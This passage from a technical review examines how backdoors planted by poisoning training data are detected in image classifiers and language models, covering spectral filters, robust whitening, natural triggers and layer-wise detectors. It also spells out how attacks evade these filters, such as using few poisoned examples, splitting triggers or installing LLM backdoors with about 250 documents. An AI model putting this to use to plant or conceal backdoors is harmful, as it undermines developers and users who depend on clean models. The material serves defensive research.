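A result from random matrix theory gives the point at which a real signal emerges from this noise. It is known as the BBP transition, after the mathematicians Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. For *n* examples in *d* dimensions, with equal clean variance in every direction, the top eigenvector contains information about the poison only if

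ε(1−ε)δ²/σ² > √(*d*/*n*).

Below this threshold, the top eigenvector is almost perpendicular to the direction of the poison, as a random direction would be. The table applies the condition to a class with 5,000 clean images, using the 4,096-number representation from Hayase and colleagues' experiments and the 64-number one from Qi and colleagues' main experiments.

| Poisoned images | Gap needed, 4,096 dimensions | Gap needed, 64 dimensions |
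|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4.4σ | 1.6σ |
| 125 | 6.1σ | 2.2σ |
| 50 | 9.6σ | 3.4σ |
| 10 | 21σ | 7.5σ |

The eigenvector starts to be useful at these gaps. In the 4,096-dimensional case, it would still be about 45 degrees away from the direction of the poison even if the gap were 1.4 times as large. The smaller representation makes the search much easier if the gap is just as large there. Real data doesn't have equal variance in every direction, so the eigenvector, like the original spectral filter, may miss poison that it should find under this condition.

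The mean is even less useful here. In 4,096 dimensions, the measured mean of 5,000 clean examples is about 0.9σ from the true mean by chance alone. The 125 poisoned images in the table would move it by only 0.15σ.

The threshold applies only to the top eigenvector. A defender could also check how far each example lies from the centre in all directions combined. In a bell-shaped cloud with 4,096 dimensions, the squared distances average 4,096σ², with a standard deviation of about 91σ². Ten poisoned images 21σ away would each add about 450σ², or five standard deviations, so this check could find them at about the distance where the eigenvector becomes informative. For 125 images at 6.1σ, the extra is only 38σ² each, too little to distinguish from normal variation. Checking examples one at a time therefore suits a few very distant examples better than a larger, closer group, which is easier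 to find through its shared direction.

The distances of real images vary much more than this, so poisoned and clean representations can overlap in length. Reducing the number of dimensions also makes the shared direction more useful relative to distance. Hayase and colleagues compared the two scoring methods after reducing and whitening their data. With 62 poisoned images and a trigger split into three pixels, scoring by distance missed 22 of the poisoned images, while scoring along the top eigenvector missed 5. With 500 poisoned images and a single-pixel trigger, scoring by distance missed 3 and scoring along the top eigenvector missed 118. Their combined score missed 5 in the first test and none in the second.

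### How few examples does an attack need?

Poisoned examples that are too few to detect matter only if they still create a backdoor. Hayase and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned images in steps from 500 to 15 and recorded both the attack's success and the number of images each filter removed. The table shows results for a single-pixel trigger and a single wave pattern, both with the target label "deer".

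| Poisoned images | One pixel: success | Removed: spectral / robust whitening | Wave: success | Removed: spectral / robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 / 500 | 97.5% | 19 / 493 |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 / 249 | 96.1% | 2 / 249 |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 / 122 | 91.2% | 0 / 123 |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 / 59 | 74.4% | 0 / 62 |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 / 30 | 31.8% | 0 / 28 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 / 0 | 0.3% | 0 / 0 |

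An attacker can plant a working backdoor and evade the plain spectral filter over a wide range of poison counts. The pixel attack begins to work at around 62 poisoned images, and the filter still misses more than half of the poison at 250. The filter fails against the wave attack at every count where that attack works.

Robust whitening closes this gap. It found nearly all of the poisoned images when there were only 31, a number at which the pixel attack barely worked. It found none only when there were 15, and neither attack worked at that number. Three clean-label attacks followed a similar pattern. With 62 poisoned images, they succeeded between 26% and 86% of the time, and robust whitening removed every poisoned image. With 31, none succeeded more than about 5% of the time.

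The test partly favored the defender. Hayase and colleagues' method for finding the poisoned label was correct for every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time, but they report no results for weaker attacks. The test also put the defender at a disadvantage by tying the filter's removal limit to the amount of poison, so the filter could discard only 22 images when 15 were poisoned. A defender who can spare several hundred images might catch poison that this filter missed.

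Other pairs of classes are harder to defend. The attack with 125 deer and a three-pixel trigger completely evaded robust whitening and succeeded about half the time. But when the attacker used 500 images with the same pixels and classes, the filter removed 461 of them, and the success rate fell from 99.6% to 0.7%. When all 125 images carried the same pixel, the filter removed every one. The filter missed the poison only when the attacker used few images and split them among three pixels, with about 42 images each.

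The result was similar for dogs labelled as cats. With three pixels, the filter removed 400 poisoned images when there were 500, but only 1 when there were 125. The attack with 125 images succeeded 53% of the time before filtering and 67% after it. So a backdoor can work with too few poisoned examples for a strong filter to find, although these attacks were much less reliable than those that used more.

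Qi and colleagues tested whether using very few poisoned images would keep their ordinary blended attack from being detected. With 50 poisoned images, about 1% of the target class, the attack succeeded 69.7% of the time. Robust whitening still removed 84% of the poisoned images, and the success rate fell to 8.7%. With 100 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 81.4% of the time and the filter removed 97% of them. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the separation between poisoned and clean images' representations just by lowering the poison rate. Their adaptive version of the attack was much harder to detect with 150 poisoned images, but with 50 it rarely worked.

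More elaborate, inconspicuous triggers can also require more poisoned examples, which can make the poisoning easier to detect. Qi and colleagues tried three attacks that used reflections, slight warping and wave patterns as triggers. To get a worthwhile success rate from poisoned data alone, they had to poison 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 1,000 images. At that rate, the poisoned and clean images formed visibly separate groups when plotted.

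### A backdoor from a single example

In theory, an attacker may need only one poisoned example. Earlier proofs assumed that the attacker knew the whole training set or its exact distribution. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one example can be enough for an attacker who knows only the number of clean examples *n*, a limit *R* on their length, the range of the model's outputs and the details of training.

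To backdoor a linear classifier, the attacker picks a random direction, places an example *x*ₚ at a distance *r* along it and gives the example the target label. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given example, so with high probability the cosine of the angle between *x*ₚ and every clean example is smaller than a small number τ. To use the backdoor later, the attacker adds a multiple of *x*ₚ to an input.

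Training looks for a weight vector *f* that is short but still gives each example a score of at least 1 on the correct side of the boundary. A constant *C* sets how heavily it penalises examples that fall short. The proof supposes that training has finished and the poisoned example has fallen short, and then derives a contradiction:

1. At the optimum, *f* is *C* times a weighted sum of the examples that don't exceed the required score, each counted with the sign of its label.
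2. The poisoned example is in this sum, so it contributes *Cr*² to its own score.
3. The clean examples can reduce that score by at most *CnτRr*, because each is at most *R* long and nearly perpendicular to *x*ₚ.
4. The poisoned example's score is therefore at least *C*(*r*² − *nτRr*), which exceeds 1 whenever

*r* > ½(*nτR* + √(*n*²τ²*R*² + 4/*C*)).

If *r* is large enough, the poisoned example always creates a working backdoor. A clean input scores at least −*B*, where *B* is the limit on the model's output. Adding *B* times *x*ₚ raises the score by at least *B*, which is enough to give any input the target label.

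This proof requires a poisoned example that is an extreme outlier. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, τ would have to be about 0.09 for a 95% chance that all the cosines fall below it. The formula then requires a poisoned example more than 4,000 times as long as the longest clean image. Checking the length of each input would reveal it.

Much shorter poisoned examples worked in the experiments. When Peinemann and colleagues trained classifiers to tell vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, one poisoned example no longer than the longest clean image was enough to make them assign the attacker's label to every patched test image. The patch that activated the backdoor was more conspicuous, at about four times the length of the longest clean image.

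A poisoned example of ordinary length may still be detectable. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so photographs vary very little in most directions. A random point at the same distance therefore looks like static, whereas it would blend in if clean images varied equally in every direction. Whitening the raw images would probably make the random point stand out. Peinemann and colleagues deliberately don't study detection and leave open whether such an attack could evade a filter.

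They also consider a direction in which the clean data is always zero, such as a pixel that is black in every clean training image. The poisoned example then needs a length only slightly more than 1/√*C*, and the poisoned linear classifier makes exactly the same predictions on clean inputs as one trained without it. Testing the model on clean data therefore can't reveal the backdoor, but searching the training data reveals it immediately because only the poisoned example has a nonzero value in that position.

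The theorem for neural networks needs stronger assumptions. The layers must be very wide, have no bias terms and stay close to their random starting weights during training. The attacker must also know how quickly the output can change near the poisoned example. The proof tracks the angle between the poisoned and clean examples from layer to layer, and it holds only if they stay different enough that the clean examples don't cancel the poison's effect. Because the proof relies on a difference in the representations, it is weak evidence that a single poisoned example could go undetected in them.

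The trigger in this theorem is also obvious. In a network without offsets, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by ten. The attacker can therefore add such a large multiple of the poisoned example that the original input hardly affects the output.

### Fixed numbers in growing datasets

Small numbers of poisoned examples may matter most for language models, because their training sets are so large. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

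At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

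If the attacker's requirement stays constant while the defender's doesn't, larger datasets favour the attacker. For *m* poisoned examples among *n*, where *m* is much smaller than *n*, the condition for an informative top eigenvector becomes roughly

δ/σ > (*dn*)^(1/4) / √*m*.

With a hundred times as much clean data, the same number of poisoned examples must lie about 3.2 times as far from the clean ones to be detected. If that gap stays the same, detection takes ten times as many poisoned examples. In the 4,096-dimensional example, a gap of 6.1σ was enough to detect 125 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones. Among 500,000, it would take about 1,200. An attack that still works with 125 could then use any number from 125 to just under about 1,200 without this filter finding it.

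The same formula gives a rough estimate for Souly and colleagues' models. Suppose all the training documents were as long as the average poisoned one, and a defender had a 4,096-number representation of each, with equal variance in every direction. The 250 poisoned documents would have to lie about 26σ from the clean ones for the smallest model and 56σ for the largest. The study's main experiments measure how well the attack works, so they can't show whether the real gap is that large.

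These particular documents might be easy to find without examining representations, because hundreds of random tokens in a row are very improbable text. Souly and colleagues point out that such checks can raise false alarms, since real data is full of oddities. On the same assumptions, the largest model's training set contains about 155 million documents. A check that wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000 would flag about 15,500 of them, compared with 250 poisoned ones. The flags would be poor evidence of an attack, but the developer could discard all the flagged documents and lose only about 0.01% of the training set.

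A defender can also raise the poison rate among the examples being inspected by choosing which ones to group together. In the fine-tuning experiments, half of the harmful requests had a trigger and a compliant answer, and the other half had no trigger and a refusal. The poison rate might be well below 1% across the entire dataset, but it would be 50% among the harmful requests, however many harmless examples there were. Image filters get this advantage from class labels. Web text for pretraining has no such labels, so a defender would have to find another way to group it.

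Even without a filter, the pretraining backdoors may not last. They weakened when training continued on clean data, and in Souly and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant removed them. The tests used fairly small models, and results from other researchers are mixed.

Most evidence on representation filters comes from much higher poison rates. The lowest rate in the tests on code models was 1%, more than 6,000 times the rate for Souly and colleagues' largest models. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a related kind of filter against poisoned fine-tuning examples meant to make a model reveal private data. It applies three text anomaly detectors to the instructions, the responses or both, and most of these combinations found no poisoned examples. The best combination missed more than half of them and scored 0.378 on a scale where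 1 means finding all the poison with no false alarms. The poisoned examples read like ordinary training data and contained no gibberish or harmful content.

However, these detectors represent text using their own models or general-purpose embeddings rather than the poisoned model, so they can't benefit if training amplifies the signal. A filter that used the poisoned model's representations might do better.

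## Can a trigger be told apart from a natural feature?

When a filter finds a small group of training examples far from the rest, a defender can't tell from that result how the group got there. An attacker may have added it, or someone may have photographed a few birds at night. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no general method can settle this. Theorems in robust statistics assume that clean data has some known structure, such as few extreme values, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Without one, they argue, a trigger can't be distinguished from the data's natural features.

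### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and kept the label "cat". Adding a hat to other photographs then made networks trained on this dataset more likely to label them as cats. The pasted hats looked slightly artificial, but better editing could make them look real, and a person checking the dataset would then find only correctly labelled cats, some wearing hats.

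An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the photograph "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), who found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images of other classes makes a classifier more likely to label them deer.

The tennis ball is a debatable case because a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball has two reasonable labels and ImageNet allows only one. A filter would also find nothing, because the ball defines its class and the images that contain it don't form a small, unusual subgroup.

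Suppose a photographer contributes 50 pictures of a cat wearing hats to a training set. Now suppose an attacker contributes the same 50 pictures instead, to plant a backdoor. The two training sets are identical, so any detector that flags the attacker's pictures must also flag the photographer's.

Even if this argument is right, the 50 pictures might lie 10 standard deviations away from the other cats, and a spectral filter might remove all of them from both training sets. The trace would be easy to find, but it wouldn't be evidence of malice. The argument is therefore mainly about false alarms and what should count as a backdoor. It is compatible with Tran and colleagues' view that training amplifies a useful trigger, since training could amplify a useful natural feature too.

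False alarms may not matter much to a defender who can spare 50 pictures, but they matter more when those pictures are the only examples of something the model needs to recognise. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features that improve a classifier's accuracy appear in only a few training examples.

A defender can also use information from outside the data. In the grey-pixel attack, a person can see that the "birds" are airplanes. But this relies on the assumption that poisoned images have the wrong labels, and the hat attack violates it. Khaddaj and colleagues find a similar weakness in other defenses:

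- Some assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, but a hat needn't fit that description.
- Some assume that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones, but examples with correct labels might help.
- Some assume that a model can classify well using only features that are more common than the poison, but real datasets contain many useful rare features.

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a way to make poisoned images without editing any photographs. The method searches collections such as ImageNet for objects that already appear alongside the labeled objects. An attacker can use one of these accompanying objects as the trigger and change the labels of the photographs that contain it. Models trained on these photographs behaved like those trained on photographs that researchers had staged for the purpose. A defender who looked for signs of editing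 in such images would find none, though the labels would still be wrong.

### Can a filter cope with natural variety?

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their filter needs poisoned examples to differ from clean ones much more than clean ones differ from each other. But it removed every triggered car from a "pets" class that combined cats and dogs, in all eight runs. When they reversed the attack and labelled triggered cats and dogs as automobiles, the filter caught every poisoned image in four runs and missed between one and six in each of the other four. After retraining, none of the 16 attacks succeeded more than 0.3% of the time.

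These results show that a trigger can add more variance than a large natural division within a class. Two equal groups add about a quarter of the squared distance between their means to the variance, while poison at a rate of 5% adds only about a twentieth of the squared distance between the poisoned and clean means. If the two directions were otherwise similar, the poisoned cars would have to be more than twice as far from the average pet as cats were from dogs for the top eigenvector to point towards the poison.

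But one merged class isn't enough to answer Khaddaj and colleagues' objection. Cats and dogs each made up half of the class, and the network had no need to distinguish them. A harder case would be a natural group as small as the poisoned one, with a feature that helps the network choose the label. The experiment also couldn't measure false alarms of this kind, because the filter removes a fixed number of images from every class, even if none are poisoned. A closer test would put 250 genuine but unusual birds in an otherwise ordinary clean class and count how many the filter removed.

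Defenses have done worse in tests with everyday objects. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used objects such as sunglasses, bandanas and tattoos as triggers in face recognition models. The spectral filter found only 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs, depending on the object, and removing them reduced attack success by less than 2%. Activation clustering found 41% to 54% of the poisoned photographs but wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones.

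The researchers suggest that the network may already represent such objects because clean photographs contain them. They measured correlations of 0.33 to 0.86 between the activations for clean and triggered photographs. The lower correlations are low enough to allow for a difference that a better filter might detect, and the researchers didn't test robust whitening.

The poison rate, which the researchers set at 25%, may also explain much of the failure. If that was a share of the whole training set, and the clean photographs were divided equally among ten people, then about three quarters of the photographs with the target label were poisoned. A filter designed to find a minority would do badly under those conditions, however unusual the trigger. Repeating the experiment at a rate of a few percent would show whether the objects themselves make detection difficult.

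### The strongest feature in the data

Every defense needs an assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, a condition they consider closely tied to the attack's success.

They define a feature as any yes-or-no rule about an image, such as "has cat ears" or "contains the trigger". The feature's support is the set of training examples for which the answer is yes. To measure the feature's effect, they train many models on random subsets of the data and test each model on the support examples it wasn't trained on. For each example, they record the margin, which is the score of the example's label minus the highest score of any other label.

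Let *g*(*k*) be the average margin when the training subset contains exactly *k* examples with the feature. The strength of the feature at *k* is

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

the average gain from one more example. If *p* training examples carry the trigger and each subset contains a share α of the training set, a subset has about α*p* of them. The assumption is that at this point, the trigger is stronger than every other feature with a support of size *p*, by at least some margin δ.

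Khaddaj and colleagues justify this with the mean value theorem. A model trained without poisoned examples should do badly on triggered images, so *g*(0) is low. If the attack works, *g*(*p*) is high. The *p* steps between them add up to *g*(*p*) − *g*(0), so at least one step must be no smaller than

(*g*(*p*) − *g*(0)) / *p*.

So a successful attack must have substantial strength at some value of *k*. But the defender may measure it at a different value, and a natural feature could still be stronger.

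For example, suppose 750 images carry a trigger that the network learns quickly, with *g*(*k*) = *g*(0) + 10(1 − *e*^(−*k*/50)). The first 150 images provide 95% of the possible gain. Suppose also a natural feature appears in another 750 images and raises its margin steadily by a total of 1.

| Examples with the feature in the subset | Trigger's strength | Natural feature's strength |
|---|---|---|
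| 0 | 0.20 | 0.0013 |
| 225 (30% of them) | 0.0022 | 0.0013 |
| 375 (50% of them) | 0.0001 | 0.0013 |

The trigger's total effect is ten times the natural feature's, but the trigger is much weaker when subsets contain half the data. With that much data, the network has already learned the trigger, so another example adds almost nothing. A more effective trigger can therefore be harder to find this way.

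Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, so a defense would have no reason to prefer the attacker's trigger. But they measure a natural feature's strength only on examples that already have it. A rare dog breed could be a strong feature because each new training photograph greatly improves the model's recognition of that breed. Even so, an attacker may not be able to make the model classify a truck as that breed by adding something to the picture.

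The justification is also weaker for clean-label attacks. In the hat example, the poisoned images really are cats, so a model trained without hats can label most of them correctly. *g*(0) is therefore already high, and *g* may not rise much as the attacker adds hats. The attack could still succeed on photographs of other animals, but the definition of strength doesn't cover those.

### Testing the assumption with 100,000 models

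Khaddaj and colleagues tested the assumption in the eight CIFAR-10 settings they used to compare defenses. For each setting, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, which took about a day on 16 GPUs.

They used these models to estimate how much each training example affects the margin of every other example. The method, called datamodeling, gives each training example a weight and predicts a margin by adding up the weights of the examples in the subset. When predicting margins for examples with a given feature, the feature's strength is approximately the average weight of the training examples that have it minus the average weight of those that don't. For the poisoned examples, these estimates closely followed direct measurements of strength.

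They then used the true list of poisoned examples to calculate how strongly those examples affected each training image. The table shows how well this number distinguished poisoned images from clean ones, and how well a second score did so when the method had to search for the poison without the list.

| Setting | Attack success, no defense | AUROC with the true list | AUROC without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
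| 1 | 87.9% | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| 2 | 96.4% | 60.9% | 92.3% |
| 3 | 50.5% | 98.0% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 97.7% | 80.2% |
| 5 | 15.7% | 99.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 58.6% | 99.9% | 93.2% |
| 7 | 26.1% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 50.6% | 98.3% | 95.5% |

In seven of the eight settings, the poisoned images' effect on each other clearly set them apart. In setting 2, the effect had saturated, as in the numerical example. Adding poisoned images to a subset with half the data no longer changed the margin, so the measured strength was about zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues used subsets with 30% of the data, the AUROC rose from 60.9% to 99.3%. They also used these smaller subsets for the 92.3% in the last column.

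These results don't support a simple link between success and measured strength. The attack in setting 2 succeeded 96.4% of the time but had almost no measured strength at the original subset size. The attack in setting 5 succeeded only 15.7% of the time, yet its poisoned images were almost perfectly distinguishable. A defender could try several subset sizes to avoid saturation, but wouldn't have the list of poisoned images that revealed the problem here.

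The test also doesn't compare the trigger directly with natural features. A high AUROC shows that poisoned images affect other poisoned images more than they affect clean ones. Near-identical photographs of one car might also affect each other more than they affect other images. To show that the trigger is the strongest feature, one would have to compare the poisoned images with natural groups of the same size.

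Without the list, the method searches for groups of images that strongly affect each other. It tries ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120, with 1,000 random starting points for each, and gives high scores to images that often appear in the groups it finds. These scores were less accurate than those that used the true list, especially in settings 3 and 4, but removing the highest-scoring images still reduced attack success to below 4% in every setting.

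Khaddaj and colleagues also prove that an exact search would find precisely the poisoned examples if the assumption holds and the predicted margins are accurate enough. But in the proof, every set of *p* examples counts as a feature. Swapping one poisoned example for a clean one gives such a set, and it is nearly as strong as the real trigger. The advantage δ must therefore be very small when *p* is large, and the predictions must be extremely accurate to detect it. The experiments are better evidence for the method than this guarantee is.

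### Backdoors in models that nobody attacked

Natural features also cause problems for defenders who have only the finished model. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran the TrojAI program to detect backdoors in such models. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes "natural Trojans" that models learn from misleading patterns in ordinary data. A model might associate cows with grass, for example, because most of its training photographs of cows were taken in fields. An attacker could exploit this association without having planted it.

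Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for triggers in 56 downloaded models they believed to be clean. They found 315, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the image caused the model to give 93.8% of the validation images the same wrong label. A planted patch they used for comparison covered 4.6% of the image. In a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the result for 90% of test reviews.

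These triggers seem to come largely from the training data. Tao and colleagues designed some to work on three CIFAR-10 models, then tested them on five others with different architectures. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time, apparently because the different networks had learned some of the same exploitable features from the same images.

However, these triggers aren't all natural in the way antlers are. Tao and colleagues found them by optimizing changes to the input, and the results may not resemble anything in a real photograph. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) defines a natural trigger more narrowly, as a strong pattern in clean training data that corresponds to one label. The tennis ball fits this definition, but an optimized patch might not. Some of the other triggers replace half of an image with part of another, so a changed label is less surprising.

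The study shows that finding a small trigger that works on many inputs isn't enough to prove that someone planted it. Methods that inspect a finished model by searching for such triggers may therefore find a real weakness but wrongly flag it as an attack.

Planted triggers don't always have natural counterparts. Tao and colleagues looked for natural versions of WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image. The best ones they found in 20 CIFAR-10 models succeeded only 31.5% of the time on average, compared with 88.3% for patches. A strong response to this kind of warping might therefore be a good reason to suspect an attack.

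Tao and colleagues also tested whether activation clustering could detect images that carried natural triggers. A high silhouette score counted as a sign of a backdoor, but sets with triggered images scored similarly to clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher. They attribute this to natural triggers using features the model has already learned for ordinary images.

This result shows that a trigger can change the label without producing clusters that this method can detect. Planted triggers might not be equally well hidden, because the models had never trained on the optimized triggers, and so training couldn't have amplified them in the way Tran and colleagues describe. The test also didn't measure whether someone who knew which images carried a trigger could separate them.

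*EX-RAY* (2021) tries to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones by comparing two sets of internal features. The first set contains the features that distinguish the source class from the target class, and the second contains the features that change when a suspected trigger is added to a source image. If the two sets overlap enough, the method classifies the trigger as natural. It classifies a model as clean if all the triggers it finds are natural.

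In the earlier two-dimensional example, source examples were centred at (−4, 0) and target examples at (4, 0). A trigger that moved source images to (4, 8) would change the second coordinate, which doesn't distinguish the classes, so this test might identify it as planted. A trigger that moved them to (4, 0) would change only the first coordinate, which does distinguish the classes, and would pass as natural. The method therefore assumes that attackers don't choose natural features of the target class as triggers, such as antlers for deer.

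A defender can sometimes remove the weakness without deciding where it came from. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model on images with newly generated patch triggers. The success rate of natural patches fell from 95% to 27%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. Triggers that replaced half the image still worked every time. This repair may be more useful to a company deploying the model than knowing whether someone planted the weakness, but it wouldn't help identify an attacker.

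### Does the defender need to know what the attacker wants?

With language models, it is even less clear which responses count as backdoors. In a LessWrong forum post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that a model will answer in Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". Like a trigger, the phrase reliably changes the model's behaviour, but users want that change. Because models follow so many instructions like this, a search for every phrase that changes their behaviour would produce many false positives.

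Hughes and colleagues claim that a defender who has a model's weights but not its training data cannot defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. Such a defender might guess the objective and look, for example, for phrases that make the model answer harmful requests. MacDiarmid and colleagues' sleeper-agent probe relied on a similar guess.

The Spanish example gives good reason to think that a defender needs some idea of what behaviour is unwanted. But Hughes and colleagues also argue that a good backdoor by definition leaves no trace until its trigger appears. This holds for the model's ordinary outputs, but the weights or representations could still contain a trace. Their claim also doesn't apply to defenders who have the training data. Robust whitening, for example, can find poisoned data without knowing the target class.

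Knowing the objective may not be enough to find the trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained several hundred backdoored language models. Their post focuses on six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and on backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests or change the sentiment of its answers. They measured the length of the internal direction associated with refusal at each layer, but the lengths were too similar in backdoored and clean models to tell them apart reliably.

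They also added 12,000 random tokens from each model's vocabulary, along with a list of likely triggers, to harmful prompts and recorded which ones made the model comply. The planted trigger often worked very well, but so did many others. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked near the middle. The training had made the models easier to manipulate in general, so a defender could tell that something was wrong but could not identify the trigger. A more careful attacker might avoid this side effect.

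Hughes and colleagues then searched for triggers by optimizing text added to a prompt. The search found phrases that made the models comply, but never the planted trigger. When they also rewarded the search for changing the refusal direction, it found more effective phrases, but still not the planted trigger. A third method, which measured how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights involved in refusal, recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

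## If the trace fades in one layer, does it show up elsewhere?

When a filter finds nothing in the last hidden layer, someone who expects a trace can still argue that triggered and clean inputs must differ somewhere inside the network, because a working backdoor makes the network treat them differently. Unlike Tran and colleagues' original argument, this weaker claim doesn't specify where defenders should look or what they should measure.

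Taken literally, the claim that a trace missing from one layer shows up in another is almost impossible to refute. A poisoned airplane image already differs from a clean bird image at the input, because it shows an airplane with a grey pixel. Each stage of the network computes its output from the previous stage's output, so it can lose a difference between two groups but can't create one. If someone who knows which examples are poisoned can separate the groups at one stage with a boundary of any shape, they can also do so at every earlier stage.

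Early stages keep at least as much information about the poison as late ones. But early on, the difference between poisoned and clean images is tiny compared with the ordinary variation between photographs, which is why the spectral filter failed on raw pixels. Later stages amplify the difference, but may also move the poisoned examples towards the target class. A filter should work best after most of the amplification but before most of that movement, which may not be at the last hidden layer.

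The claim that a successful backdoor always leaves a trace somewhere is useful only if its proponents specify in advance where a defender will look and what they will measure. Otherwise, they can always blame a failure on looking in the wrong place. A backdoor would refute the claim if it worked reliably while all of those inspections did no better than chance. Inspecting a model provably can fail for some specially constructed backdoors, but the evidence here comes from ordinary networks. Looking in more places also raises more false alarms. If a defender inspects 17 layers and each inspection has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 16% of clean datasets will set off at least one.

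### Combining every layer

Most of the attacks described so far give every triggered image the same label. In an all-to-all attack, the attacker changes each triggered image's label to the next class, so airplanes are labeled as automobiles and automobiles as birds. In an untargeted attack, the attacker gives each poisoned image a random label.

*FLARE* plots the representations of 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images at several layers of backdoored networks. When an all-to-all attack used a patch trigger, the poisoned and clean images separated in early and middle layers, but the separation faded in deeper ones. When the attack used WaNet's image warping instead, the two groups did not evidently separate in most layers. These plots compress each representation to two numbers, so they could hide a real difference.

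The FLARE detector searches for poisoned training examples using all of a network's layers at once. The defender first trains the network on the suspect data. Each layer produces many feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording how strongly a pattern appears in each part of an image. FLARE measures how unusual each value in a map is, using the mean and variance the network has stored for that map, and keeps only the most unusual value. This gives a list of numbers for each image. FLARE then compresses these lists and looks for dense groups of images.

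Most filters inspect one label at a time, but FLARE pools images from all labels. In the last few layers, each clean class forms its own group and might be mistaken for poison, so FLARE drops layers from the end until the clean images form one group. It then splits the data in two and flags the group that stays together over the wider range of densities, on the assumption that images sharing a trigger will cluster tightly. In one test, dropping the late layers reduced the share of clean images wrongly flagged from 20.15% to zero.

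The table compares FLARE with activation clustering, which uses only the last hidden layer. The attacker poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set in each of the 22 attacks.

| Type of attack | Number of attacks | Poison found by activation clustering | Poison found by FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 8 | 0–99.9% | 98.1–100% |
| All-to-all | 7 | 0–0.04% | 95.8–100% |
| Untargeted | 7 | 0–0.7% | 80.5–100% |

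FLARE never flagged more than 0.27% of the clean images in these tests. Its lowest detection rate, 80.5%, was for the untargeted WaNet attack, where it missed about 970 poisoned images. Even so, the attack succeeded only 1.8% of the time after retraining, about the same as for a network trained on clean data. False alarms were more common on Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection with 200 labels, where FLARE flagged 2.89% of the images when none were poisoned.

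Activation clustering may have come closer to working in the all-to-all tests than the table suggests, by separating poisoned images from clean ones but discarding the wrong group. In every test, it flagged about 10% of the clean images, or 4,500, which is the number of clean images with one label. After retraining on the rest, accuracy on clean images fell by nine to ten points, as expected if the network had lost one of its ten classes. The method had probably discarded one label's clean images and kept the 500 or so poisoned ones, which would be hard to do unless the two groups were separate in the last hidden layer. These failures are therefore only weak evidence that the separation had faded there.

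FLARE differs from activation clustering in other ways besides its choice of layers, so comparing the two can't show how much the extra layers helped. In five attacks, a version of FLARE that kept one number per layer found between 88% and 100% of the poisoned samples, while the full version, which keeps one per feature map, found at least 99.98%. The added detail helps, but running FLARE on the last hidden layer alone would be a fairer test of the extra layers.

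The results can also depend on a setting that controls how many layers FLARE drops. Doubling it from its usual value didn't change the results for four of five attacks, but for the fifth, a clean-label attack, it raised the share of clean images wrongly flagged from zero to 34%.

The hardest test used Qi and colleagues' adaptive patch attack. FLARE found 92.1% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.05% of the clean ones. But Qi and colleagues designed the attack to evade single-layer filters, not FLARE, and its stealth depends on using little poison. The FLARE test used about 5,000 mislabelled images, while Qi and colleagues' main tests used 150. The 7.9% that FLARE missed is about 395 images, more than twice as many as Qi and colleagues needed for a working backdoor. An attacker who knew how FLARE works might try varying the trigger so that the poisoned images don't form a tight group.

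### Where is the gap widest?

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* proposes a way to choose which layer to inspect, using only clean images, so that a defender doesn't have to check every layer. The method searches the second half of the network for the layer where a class's clean images move most sharply towards their mean. The critical layer, where the gap between clean and triggered images is widest, is usually that layer or one of the two before it. At this depth, clean images of birds already have similar representations, but the trigger has not yet taken effect.

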